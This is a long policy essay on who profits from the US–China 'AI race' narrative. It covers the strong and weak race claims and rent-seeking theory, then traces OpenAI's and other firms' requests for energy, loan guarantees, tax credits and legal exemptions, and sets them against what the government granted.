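# Who benefits from promoting the AI race narrative

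## What the race narrative says and how a story can pay

The United States and China develop most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2017, politicians, executives and military officials, most of them American, have described the two countries as competitors in a race for AI supremacy that one of them will win. This story is the race narrative. American officials now cite it as the reason for policies as different as limits on chip sales to China and faster permits for data centres at home. Some of the people who repeat it earn money or win office when others believe it.

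The race narrative can be traced fairly clearly to 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed immediately, according to Yi-Ling Liu's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, May 2026). The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS likened the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* headline of October 2018. By June 2025, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), the fear of a world under Chinese AI had become one of the few beliefs that Donald Trump and Joe Biden shared.

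### A race with a finish line and a race without one

People who speak of a race may mean either of two things. The strong race claim is that both countries are rushing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work people can do, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people, and that the first to succeed will gain lasting dominance. The weak race claim is that the two countries compete over AI capability, markets and military use, with no single moment that decides the contest.

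*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs the reasoning behind the strong claim from its advocates' writings. The reasoning starts with AI systems good enough to do AI research. Each generation speeds up work on the next, so the leader pulls further ahead, and rivals who start months behind may be unable to catch up. The leader then uses these systems to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. At some point it could disarm every rival with little harm to itself, a position strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. The argument also requires the leader to keep control of its own superintelligence, which is far from a safe assumption.

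The AI race has a finish line only if AI research accelerates itself. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that only a sudden takeoff would create a single point at which one side has lost, and adds that everyone he knows who expects such a takeoff also expects it to end in disaster. The analyst Dan Wang, in a piece from the Lowy Institute, doubts that the winner would keep its lead, because America could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb and Chinese laboratories are well placed to follow American ones closely.

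The strong claim nevertheless has official backing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both hold that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI before authoritarian states do. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes the same idea entering government. American officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general, but their worry then narrowed to what China might do if it reached AGI first.

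Others use "race" to mean something closer to a contest for market share. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is the chips, models and software that customers build on. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI as saying that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world". A country can lose customers one year and win them back the next. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* likens this kind of contest to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons.

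*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump White House released on 23 July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", is the best-known official text, and it falls between the weak and strong race claims. It opens by declaring the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", then says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. It compares this race to the space race, which America won, and says America must win again. The introduction does not mention AGI. In substance it makes the weak claim, but its talk of dominance and victory fits the strong claim better. This ambiguity is convenient because a speaker can take the evidence from one claim and the urgency from the other. Trump's September 2026 slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", is compatible with both claims.

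The plan has three pillars. Under the first, innovation, the White House tells agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI, to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal AI money, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission began under Biden. The second, infrastructure, covers faster permits for data centres and chip factories, a larger electricity grid, and secure computing sites for the military and intelligence agencies. Under the third, diplomacy and security, the government is to sell American AI to allies and more strictly enforce export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips, chip-making tools and related technology to China. Not all of the plan favours industry. Export controls reduce chip firms' sales, and the plan also includes worker retraining, biosecurity and research on controlling AI systems.

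### From claim to gain

A claim about a threat can benefit someone in four steps. Someone asserts the danger. Someone, often the same person, says that a particular policy follows from it. Officials, voters or investors then make a decision, and that decision leaves a particular party better off. The government's web page for *America's AI Action Plan* contains the first two steps: the claim that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid, and the conclusion that permits must be issued faster. The last two steps come later, in permit decisions and company finances.

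Suppose a data-centre company, Halden, needs a grid connection that costs $200 million, and state law makes the customer pay. Halden's chief executive tells the legislature that China connects such centres in half the time and that the state must not lose the AI race. The legislature passes a law that moves the cost to the electricity bills of four million households. Each household pays a one-time charge of $50, and Halden saves $200 million.

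Economists call that $200 million a rent, meaning income that comes from a political favour, such as a subsidy or a legal exemption, rather than from a better product. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation for why the households put up with it. The benefit is concentrated on one company, while the cost is spread over millions of people. Halden could sensibly spend $5 million on lobbyists to get the bill through. No household will spend a day at the state capitol to save $50, although the households together lose exactly what Halden gains. Olson's logic predicts that Halden will turn up at the hearing and the households won't, whether or not the chief executive was right about China.

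Halden here is both a promoter, who spreads the narrative, and a beneficiary, who gains from it, but someone can be one without being the other. The firm that sells Halden its cables profits from the bill without having mentioned China. A retired general who owns no shares and testifies for the bill out of conviction promotes the narrative and gains nothing. We also can't infer people's motives from the fact that they benefit. Halden would be $200 million better off whether or not its chief executive is sincerely frightened of China.

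Sincere and self-interested people often support the same law. Bruce Yandle, another American economist, named this pattern "Baptists and bootleggers" in 1983, after bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the bans because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave legislators a respectable reason to support the bans. A coalition on China could similarly join convinced hawks with companies that have something to sell, and the companies' self-interest would not show that the hawks were wrong about China.

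The weakest step in the race narrative is usually the one from the danger to the policy. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) covered an event that year where Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted American technology to spread around the world. Senator Ted Cruz treated the need to beat China as a reason to regulate lightly. All three could agree that there was a race, but that alone didn't determine which policy to support. Their choices also depended on something else, whether analysis, ideology or a sales target.

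Investors can also be the ones who decide. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) links talk of an AGI race to projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture, and to regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to entrench their own position. The paper treats doubt about whether AGI is feasible as no obstacle to either.

Scholars of international relations use the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a matter of national survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Ordinary questions, such as who pays and whether a cheaper way exists, then begin to look petty. Securitisation can be honest, and He and Heeks list respectable grounds for it in the case of AI, starting with the military uses of most civilian advances. Threat inflation is a more serious charge, because it means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the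 evidence supports. During the Cold War, American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, neither of which existed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likens the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

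Outsiders cannot tell directly whether a speaker is sincere, so they look for costly signals, meaning conduct that an insincere speaker would find too expensive to imitate. Halden's warning to the legislature cost the company nothing. Its alarm would have been easier to believe if it had offered to pay for the connection itself, provided the state hurried.

### The case that the race is a fiction

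The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found in its 2019 report that the loudest proponents of an "AI arms race" were mostly people from the technology industry and the American defence establishment. In a longer account in 2023, the institute described how institutions formed around this talking point. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired a congressionally mandated commission on AI and national security. When it closed in October 2021, he and its other leader continued to pursue the same aims through a privately funded body.

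The institute found companies and their allies citing the race to argue against antitrust and privacy laws and for public money for AI. A photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 twelve former senior security officials warned that antitrust bills would endanger the country. *Politico* then found that all twelve had ties to organisations that had links to big technology firms or received money from them. But in his competition order of July 2021, Biden rejected the idea that domestic monopolies were the answer to foreign ones.

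Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, turned such observations into a general argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which circulated in 2025 and came out in a Springer volume in 2026. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger forms of the race narrative come almost exclusively from the West and do not match the way China frames AI. Many of the narrative's prominent promoters stand to gain through investment, looser rules or influence. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the narrative of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He argues there, and again in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, that the existing race to AGI is between companies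 that are mainly American. He thinks it plausible that a lead in AI could at some point become permanent, but he objects to the claim that China is racing for one.

The thesis therefore makes two claims, that the story is false and that the people who tell it profit from it, and the second cannot prove the first. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, presents evidence for both. Liu's article, which draws largely on that paper, presents advertisements, testimony and submissions to government alongside lobbying, donations and careers. For example, the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan. Six months later the White House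 had its own plan for winning, and one of the plan's three signatories, Michael Kratsios, was a former managing director of Scale AI.

This kind of tracing can establish who said what, what they wanted at the time, and who used to work for whom. It cannot establish that Kratsios would have signed something different had he spent those years elsewhere, or what Wang believes. Transformer also describes different circles of companies and funders around the Biden and Trump administrations. That fits the thesis, but two governments with rival backers would also agree on the premise if it were sound. The authors have connections too. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for research bodies that the article credits with shaping Biden's China policy. Liu discloses this.

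The claim that the story is false has to rest on evidence from China. The government's AI+ Initiative, its fullest statement of AI strategy, contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 has only a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI, and Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state push for AGI would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba talk of building AGI, but Liu discounts this because their companies spend much less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This is decent evidence of China's priorities but weaker evidence of its intentions, since a state that meant to surprise its rival would be unlikely to announce it. Rendall and colleagues accordingly limit their agreement to how China behaves "in public".

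### The reply that the competition is real

Defenders of the narrative say the rivalry is real and that people have good reason to fear losing it. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks Washington is right to focus on military and economic advantage. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and finds little sign of an arms-control agreement to restrain the second. China's army has been reorganising for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". Several critics accept much of this. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls the competition real and the risks genuine. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, in an earlier paper with Stephen Cave, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), wrote that the rhetoric reflected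 real shifts in strategy, including China's ambitions. The paper already warned that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

The reply succeeds against anyone who denies the rivalry altogether, so it supports the weak race claim, but it gives much less support to the strong one. An army's interest in AI weapons does not show that its government is racing to build AGI, let alone that the first to build it would win permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the rhetoric has moved towards a race to AGI but do not think that one is under way. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and hold that the contest with China is not a race and not worth pursuing.

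The critics' older argument that China was too far behind to be much of a threat is now weaker. In a review of 62 academic publications from before 2025, He and Heeks report this argument, along with a count of 15 notable machine-learning models for China and 61 for America. Chinese models have since stayed close behind the American ones and found customers abroad, including some American technology companies. This doesn't weaken the argument that China is not aiming at AGI, which doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

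Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold in the United States. If China then began racing some years from now, that would be poor evidence that the Americans who said in 2018 that it was already racing were right.

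## What AI firms ask for: public money, energy and investment

OpenAI has published more of its requests to the American government than most companies do, so anyone can compare what it wanted with what officials later did. Four documents from March 2025 to May 2026 cover electricity, finance and computing power. In each, OpenAI justifies its requests by citing the need to stay ahead of China or, in the latest, of unnamed adversaries.

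### OpenAI's requests, March 2025 to May 2026

On 13 March, Lehane (2025), who ran global affairs at OpenAI, sent the White House a fifteen-page submission for *America's AI Action Plan*. He described American AI as approaching AGI and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's State Council had set the same date in its 2017 plan, but for a looser goal than AGI. Some of the submission concerned state AI laws and copyright, while the infrastructure chapter dealt with money and energy. Lehane began that chapter by warning that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested, and that if America was slow "the funds will flow to projects backed and shaped by the CCP".

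To prevent that, he supported government "offtake and guarantees". An offtake contract commits a buyer in advance, so agencies would promise to buy computing power, which would assure lenders of demand. He also supported tax credits, loans and other forms of "credit enhancement", in which a party with a better credit rating backs the borrower's debt. Lehane presented all of these as solutions that the Trump administration had already proposed, so he was endorsing them as much as requesting them.

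Two further ideas would have cost the Treasury little. One was a set of economic zones with faster permits, perhaps including "a national security waiver" from the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study environmental harm before they approve a project. The other was to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government put certain orders ahead of others. Lehane wanted this priority for the gas turbines, transformers and switchgear that data centres need. A town's electricity company that had ordered the same transformer would then wait longer.

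In September, OpenAI published *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), an eight-page paper about an "Electron Gap" between the United States and China. China had added 429 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of all the capacity installed in the United States. One gigawatt is roughly enough for a small American city. OpenAI wrote that if permits continued to take years, "America risks losing the race for global AI leadership". The company asked for a longer list of priority equipment, including batteries and electrical steel, and for federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. It also offered to cut its own consumption when the grid was under strain, a useful concession because engineers size a grid for its busiest hours.

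On 27 October Lehane (2025) wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that America should build 100 GW of new energy capacity a year, about twice the 51 GW he said it had added in 2024. He also asked for the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to cover grid components, AI servers and AI data centres. Congress created this tax credit in 2022 to bring chip factories home and raised it in July 2025 from 25% to 35% of a factory's cost. Under the heading "Counter the PRC [People's Republic of China] by de-risking US manufacturing expansion", he proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, and a national stockpile of copper and rare earths modelled on the oil reserve.

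The credit for data centres is the hardest of these to defend with the China argument. Chip factories face subsidised competitors in Asia, and without help a company might well build elsewhere. But in the same letter Lehane reported that OpenAI's Stargate venture already had over $400 billion of investment planned for the next three years and was ahead of schedule. Subsidising data centres that would be built anyway mostly changes who pays for them. Lehane argued that cheaper capital would draw in more private money and clear bottlenecks. That is possible, but he did not estimate how much extra building the credit would lead to.

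In the latest of the four documents, a two-page letter sent to the leaders of both houses on 26 May, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to secure "strategic compute". This would be a dedicated stock of chips, data centres, power and staff on which the government could run the most advanced models. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve but did not name a sum. He never mentioned China, but wrote of "adversaries" and of an American lead that "cannot be taken for granted". His main example was Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers were able to use OpenAI's o3 model for national security work because a supercomputer was already in place.

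This request depends least on the race narrative. A government that wants to protect its power stations from hackers who use AI needs somewhere secure to run defensive models, whether or not it is in a race with China. OpenAI would also benefit commercially, because it sells the models that would run there. But a government that pays a fair price for something it needs is not giving the seller an economic rent. Whether strategic compute creates such a rent therefore depends on the contract, specifically who may bid, at what price, and whether the machines can also run competitors' models.

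### What other companies wanted

OpenAI's rivals made the same link between China and electricity. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 extra gigawatts for AI by 2027. *Build AI in America*, a report it published that July, contrasted China's roughly 400 gigawatts of new capacity with America's several dozen and argued for faster permits and the use of federal land. Google also called for reform of permits and transmission lines in its submission in spring 2025.

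Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *The Golden Opportunity for American AI* (January 2025) that the company would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year. He warned that China might use subsidies to win over developing countries, and he wanted Washington to fund basic research and promote American AI abroad.

These companies make nearly the same argument about China, but their requests differ according to what each one lacks. Microsoft had cash and wanted customers, and all of them wanted electricity. OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion over eight years on annual revenue of about $20 billion, and it had no advertising business like those of Google and Meta, which Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025) called "wildly profitable." Cheap credit was therefore worth more to OpenAI than to its richer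 competitors. Olson's logic would predict this pattern, but sincere executives would also complain about their own firms' bottlenecks, because they know those best.

### How large is the electron gap?

The headline numbers are sound, but they measure capacity, which is what power stations could produce if they ran at full power all year. Of the 429 GW that China added in 2024, about 277 GW was solar and 80 GW was wind, according to China's National Energy Administration. Chinese solar farms, which produce nothing at night, generate about 14% of their maximum over a year, and wind farms about 24%. Together, the new solar and wind farms therefore produce an average of roughly 58 GW. If the remaining 72 GW, mostly coal, gas and hydropower, runs half the time, the total average output is around 94 GW, less than a quarter of the 429 GW added.

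China still has a large lead after this adjustment, because most of the 51 GW the United States added was also solar, and another large part was batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. A similar rough calculation gives the United States about 11 GW of steady output, so China leads by about eight to one in both capacity and steady output. Critics who object that China's additions are "only" solar and wind are right that the capacity figures overstate output, but correcting for this barely changes the ratio.

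The weaker part of the argument is the link between electricity and AI. China's electricity consumption grew by about 630 terawatt-hours in 2024, equal to an average of around 70 GW, so factories, homes and electric cars took up most of the new supply. Training AI also requires chips, and American export controls limit China's access to the best ones. The gap therefore doesn't show how much more AI China will have, though it does show that China can build power stations quickly. An AI company that waits years for a grid connection in Ohio or Virginia has a legitimate complaint.

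Lehane's October letter also confuses new generating capacity with growth in electricity demand. He wrote that China's 429 GW was more than half of all global electricity growth and that America contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%". OpenAI's September paper had taken both shares from the International Energy Agency, whose figures measure growth in demand, not new power stations. By coincidence, 51 is also 12% of 429. If China's 429 GW were just over half of the world's new capacity, America's 51 GW would be about 6%. The error overstates America's share, so it is hardly propaganda, but it suggests that OpenAI did not closely check a number on which it had based a national target.

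The target of 100 GW a year has the same problem. A hundred gigawatts of American solar capacity would supply about 24 GW on average, while the same capacity of nuclear would supply about 90 GW. The difference matters a good deal to data centres because they run day and night. AI would not need all of the new capacity, though. Stargate's original commitment was 10 GW in total, and Lehane intended the target to cover ordinary demand and the replacement of old plants too.

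### The backstop episode

On 5 November 2025, nine days after the letter to Kratsios, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, discussed chip finance in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*, Friar wanted "an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" support. She then described a guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper and let the company borrow more for the same amount of shareholders' money. When the interviewer, Sarah Krouse, asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied, "Exactly." She then praised the government for treating AI as a strategic asset and brought up competition with China. Asked about talks with the White House, she said there was "nothing to announce".

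Later that day Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. On 6 November David Sacks wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI," in a post that Dataconomy reproduced. He said that America had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". Reuters reported him as saying that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States and had not formally applied for any. The next day, unnamed officials quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) confirmed that a backstop was not under consideration.

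Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter. The guarantees Lehane requested in it were for makers of transformers, cables, steel and similar goods. If one of those suppliers went bankrupt, taxpayers would repay its lenders. OpenAI would benefit from shorter waits and perhaps lower prices, but so would every other buyer of transformers. With a guarantee for OpenAI's own data centres, by contrast, taxpayers would have to pay when OpenAI could not.

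The September paper is more awkward for Altman, because in it OpenAI supported expanding federal guarantees "to allow AI companies to confidently purchase US-made chips at scale" and listed lower financing costs for those companies as one of the benefits. The stated purpose was to give chip factories a reliable customer, but the AI company would be the borrower and its chips would go into data centres. That is very close to what Friar described on stage. Altman may have been accurate about what OpenAI had discussed with officials and what it wanted by 6 November, but OpenAI had publicly supported this sort of help two months earlier.

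His denial also left out tax credits. The October letter included a request to subsidise data centres through the chip tax credit, which costs the Treasury money even if every project succeeds.

OpenAI's critics, in turn, overstated what it had requested. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Kratsios on 18 November to ask what help they planned. She accused OpenAI of seeking Defense Production Act guarantees or grants that could prop up its commercial data centres (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), but Lehane had proposed that money for manufacturers. She was right about the tax credit, and her questions about meetings and contingency plans were fair.

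Warren (2026) sent Altman a second, sharper letter on 28 January. She noted that he had refused guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but had not rejected them for the industry as a whole. OpenAI had some of the largest commitments in the industry, so a scheme open to every company would still help it a great deal. Warren added that Sacks had not yet answered her November letter.

Altman had described an alternative. CIOL's *Let the market decide* quotes him imagining governments that "offtake a lot of computing power and get to decide how to use it". He distinguished this from guarantees for private data centres. The letter on strategic compute developed the same idea six months later.

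### What a credit or a guarantee is worth

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and all of that cost qualifies for a 35% tax credit, which would be worth $3.5 billion. Companies that make losses usually get little from tax credits because they owe little tax, but Congress allowed chip makers to take this one as a cash payment. If a wider version of the credit kept that rule, an unprofitable owner could claim the full $3.5 billion in cash.

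The size of the credit would depend on which costs qualify. If $6 billion of the $10 billion went on chips and the chips didn't qualify, the credit would fall to $1.4 billion. Warren asked Altman whether a credit for "AI server production" would include purchases of data-centre chips. The building's owner is also often a different company from the AI firm using it. In that case, the owner would claim the credit, and the AI firm would gain only to the extent that it could negotiate a lower rent.

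Suppose instead that the company borrows $10 billion for ten years, paying only interest until the end. Without a federal guarantee it pays 8%, or $800 million a year. With one it pays 5%, or $500 million. The guarantee saves it $300 million a year, or $3 billion over the ten years. Discounted at 8% a year, those savings are worth about $2 billion today.

The guarantee has a cost even though the government pays nothing at the start. Lenders charge the extra three points largely because they may not get their money back. If the company has a 5% chance of defaulting each year and lenders would lose 60% of the loan in a default, their average loss is 3% a year. The guarantee moves that risk to taxpayers, who would pay nothing in most years and $6 billion in the year the company failed. The government could cancel the subsidy by charging the company $300 million a year to cover the risk. Whether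 a guarantee is a rent therefore depends mainly on the fee, which OpenAI's papers do not discuss.

### How the story helps to raise private money

A company can benefit financially from government support that was never formally promised. Before 2008, investors lent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, at low interest rates because they assumed the US government would never let them fail, and in 2008 it rescued both. If lenders came to believe that the government would also rescue a big AI company, to avoid losing ground to China, they would accept lower interest from it and shareholders would tolerate losses for longer.

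Warren suspects that OpenAI is encouraging this belief by entangling itself with the government and the wider economy. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) rejects the comparison with banks and argues that no technology company is too big to fail. Sacks's post supports the same conclusion and also counters the race argument, because if America has five companies capable of winning, it could still win after one of them fails.

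The race narrative can also sell investments more directly. *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is among the best-known statements of the strong race claim. In it he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and expected superintelligence to follow soon after. He also forecast that by about 2030 a single computer cluster might cost a trillion dollars and use electricity equal to more than a fifth of US production. A reader who believed this would naturally want to own shares in the companies that sell chips and power.

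Aschenbrenner started an investment fund the same year and named it after the essay. Its backers included the founders of the payments company Stripe. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. The fund's regulatory filing for the end of 2025 listed about $5.5 billion in American shares and options. Such filings count an option at the value of the shares it covers, so they can greatly overstate the money invested.

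The essay is not necessarily an advertisement, since someone who truly expected AGI by 2027 would invest accordingly. A fund that bets on its founder's forecast loses money if the forecast is badly wrong, but it can profit without all of it coming true. It profits if companies spend heavily on data centres, or if enough other investors expect them to, even if AGI never arrives and China is not racing. The China chapters matter to such an investor mainly as a reason why governments might clear the way for the spending.

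OpenAI's largest building project suggests that the AI race narrative is not enough to get the best terms from lenders. In July 2026 the company was negotiating for a 10-gigawatt site in southern Ohio that was being developed by SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The project could cost more than $500 billion including chips, according to *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026). OpenAI had no investment-grade credit rating, so the developer could borrow on better terms if a stronger company guaranteed the financing, which the chipmaker Nvidia was prepared to do.

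By the time the parties signed in August, Nvidia had cut its maximum exposure from $250 billion to $105 billion. Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that Nvidia promised to support the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same price and then try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, which OpenAI must repay. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, added in November that the guarantee would start only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way.

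OpenAI did get a guarantee, but from a supplier, Nvidia. In return, Nvidia became the only chip provider for the first half of the site. It also bought a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Lenders would have valued Nvidia's guarantee much less if they had been confident that Washington would rescue OpenAI for the sake of the race. The value they placed on it suggests that they believed Sacks, or at least that they did not want to rely on a rescue.

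### What the government granted and refused

The companies have been most successful in their requests for permits, land and power. On the day he released the Action Plan, Trump signed an order to speed up permits for large data centres and find exemptions from environmental review for them. He also told the commerce secretary to set up financial support for these projects, which could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. Lehane's March submission contained nearly the same list, but he had credited the administration with these ideas, so the similarity does not prove that they came from OpenAI.

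The most concrete case is in Ohio, where the Department of Energy is leasing federal land at a former uranium plant to an affiliate of SB Energy for the data-centre campus. Japan is providing $33.3 billion for 9.2 GW of gas-fired power as part of a trade deal with Trump. E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects* links the deal's energy projects to the administration's wish to compete with China on AI infrastructure. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* that the government was using assets such as federal land to ensure that the United States "wins the AI race".

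SB Energy has agreed to pay for the grid infrastructure and for a faster clean-up of the old plant, and OpenAI (2026) promises to cover the project's own energy costs. Unlike the imaginary Halden, these companies have at least promised not to pass the costs on to households. In return, they get a very large site with power attached, when both are scarce. How much that is worth depends on the lease terms and on how long they would have waited elsewhere.

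Gardizy and colleagues reported that the American government controlled the power and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was helping to decide who would get it. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him about the site. The race with China might justify building in Ohio, but it doesn't justify choosing OpenAI over Anthropic as the tenant. An official who hands out something this valuable on grounds of national urgency gains a good deal of influence over the companies that want it.

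Public money for computing is also on its way to US intelligence agencies. In his May letter, Lehane cited a *New York Times* report from four days earlier that the White House had approved $9 billion to help the agencies catch up on AI. He asked Congress to go beyond a one-time payment of this kind. The $9 billion was for the agencies' needs, and OpenAI would have to compete for any share of it.

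The administration refused the federal backstop within a day of Friar's remark. Congress would have to pass the wider chip credit and appears not to have done so. The government does not seem to have adopted the target of 100 GW a year either. In the post that ruled out a bailout, Sacks said the government wanted to make permits and power generation easier. AI companies have had considerable help with both, but the requested $3.5 billion for each $10 billion data centre has not been granted.

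## What AI firms ask for: exemptions from law

An exemption from a law can be worth as much to a company as a subsidy, though it costs the Treasury nothing. AI firms have sought environmental waivers for power projects, as well as relief from antitrust and privacy rules, copyright claims and state AI laws.

AI firms make much the same argument each time they seek an exemption. They say a rule binds American firms but not Chinese ones, and so gives China the lead. For this argument to justify an exemption, four things must be true. The rule must deprive American companies of something they need to build better AI. Chinese companies must escape the rule and face nothing similar at home. The difference must be large enough to change who is ahead. And lifting the rule must be better than the other remedies, given what the rule protects.

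Whether a rule applies to Chinese firms depends on what it covers. A California rule on how companies build models inside the state would not apply to a laboratory in Hangzhou. But if California regulates what anyone may sell to Californians, the laboratory must comply or stay out of that market, just as Chinese toy makers must meet American safety standards to sell there. If a Chinese seller ignores such a rule, the obvious remedy is to enforce it.

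How much a law reduces a laboratory's lead depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose an American laboratory is 26 weeks ahead of its Chinese rival, and a new law requires three weeks of safety tests before each release. If research on the next model continues during the tests, the lead falls to 23 weeks and stays there. Suppose instead that the law slows all of the American laboratory's research by a tenth. The lead then shrinks by about three days every month and disappears in five years. A company that says a law will make America lose the race has to show that the law will keep slowing research.

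### Antitrust and privacy

Mark Zuckerberg's notes on breaking up Facebook were for a Senate hearing in April 2018, where he made a similar argument about privacy. He told senators that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as facial recognition, but that American firms still had to be free to innovate or they would fall behind Chinese competitors operating under different rules. He had a point, since face recognition improves with more faces and Chinese companies had many to use. In 2021, however, Facebook shut down its face-recognition system and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. This does not seem to have set America back in AI.

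The campaign against antitrust bills was larger. In 2021 members of Congress introduced several bills aimed at Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The main Senate bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. Twelve former security officials, whose industry ties *Politico* exposed, asked House leaders to delay the bills until someone had studied the effects on national security. They argued that weakening the American companies might cede ground to China. The group included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, and Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence.

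A ban on rigging search results does not directly restrict AI research. The best version of the officials' argument is that profits from search and online shops pay for the research. But Alphabet, Google's parent, made a $76 billion profit in 2021 after spending nearly $32 billion on research and development, so it could have earned much less without cutting research.

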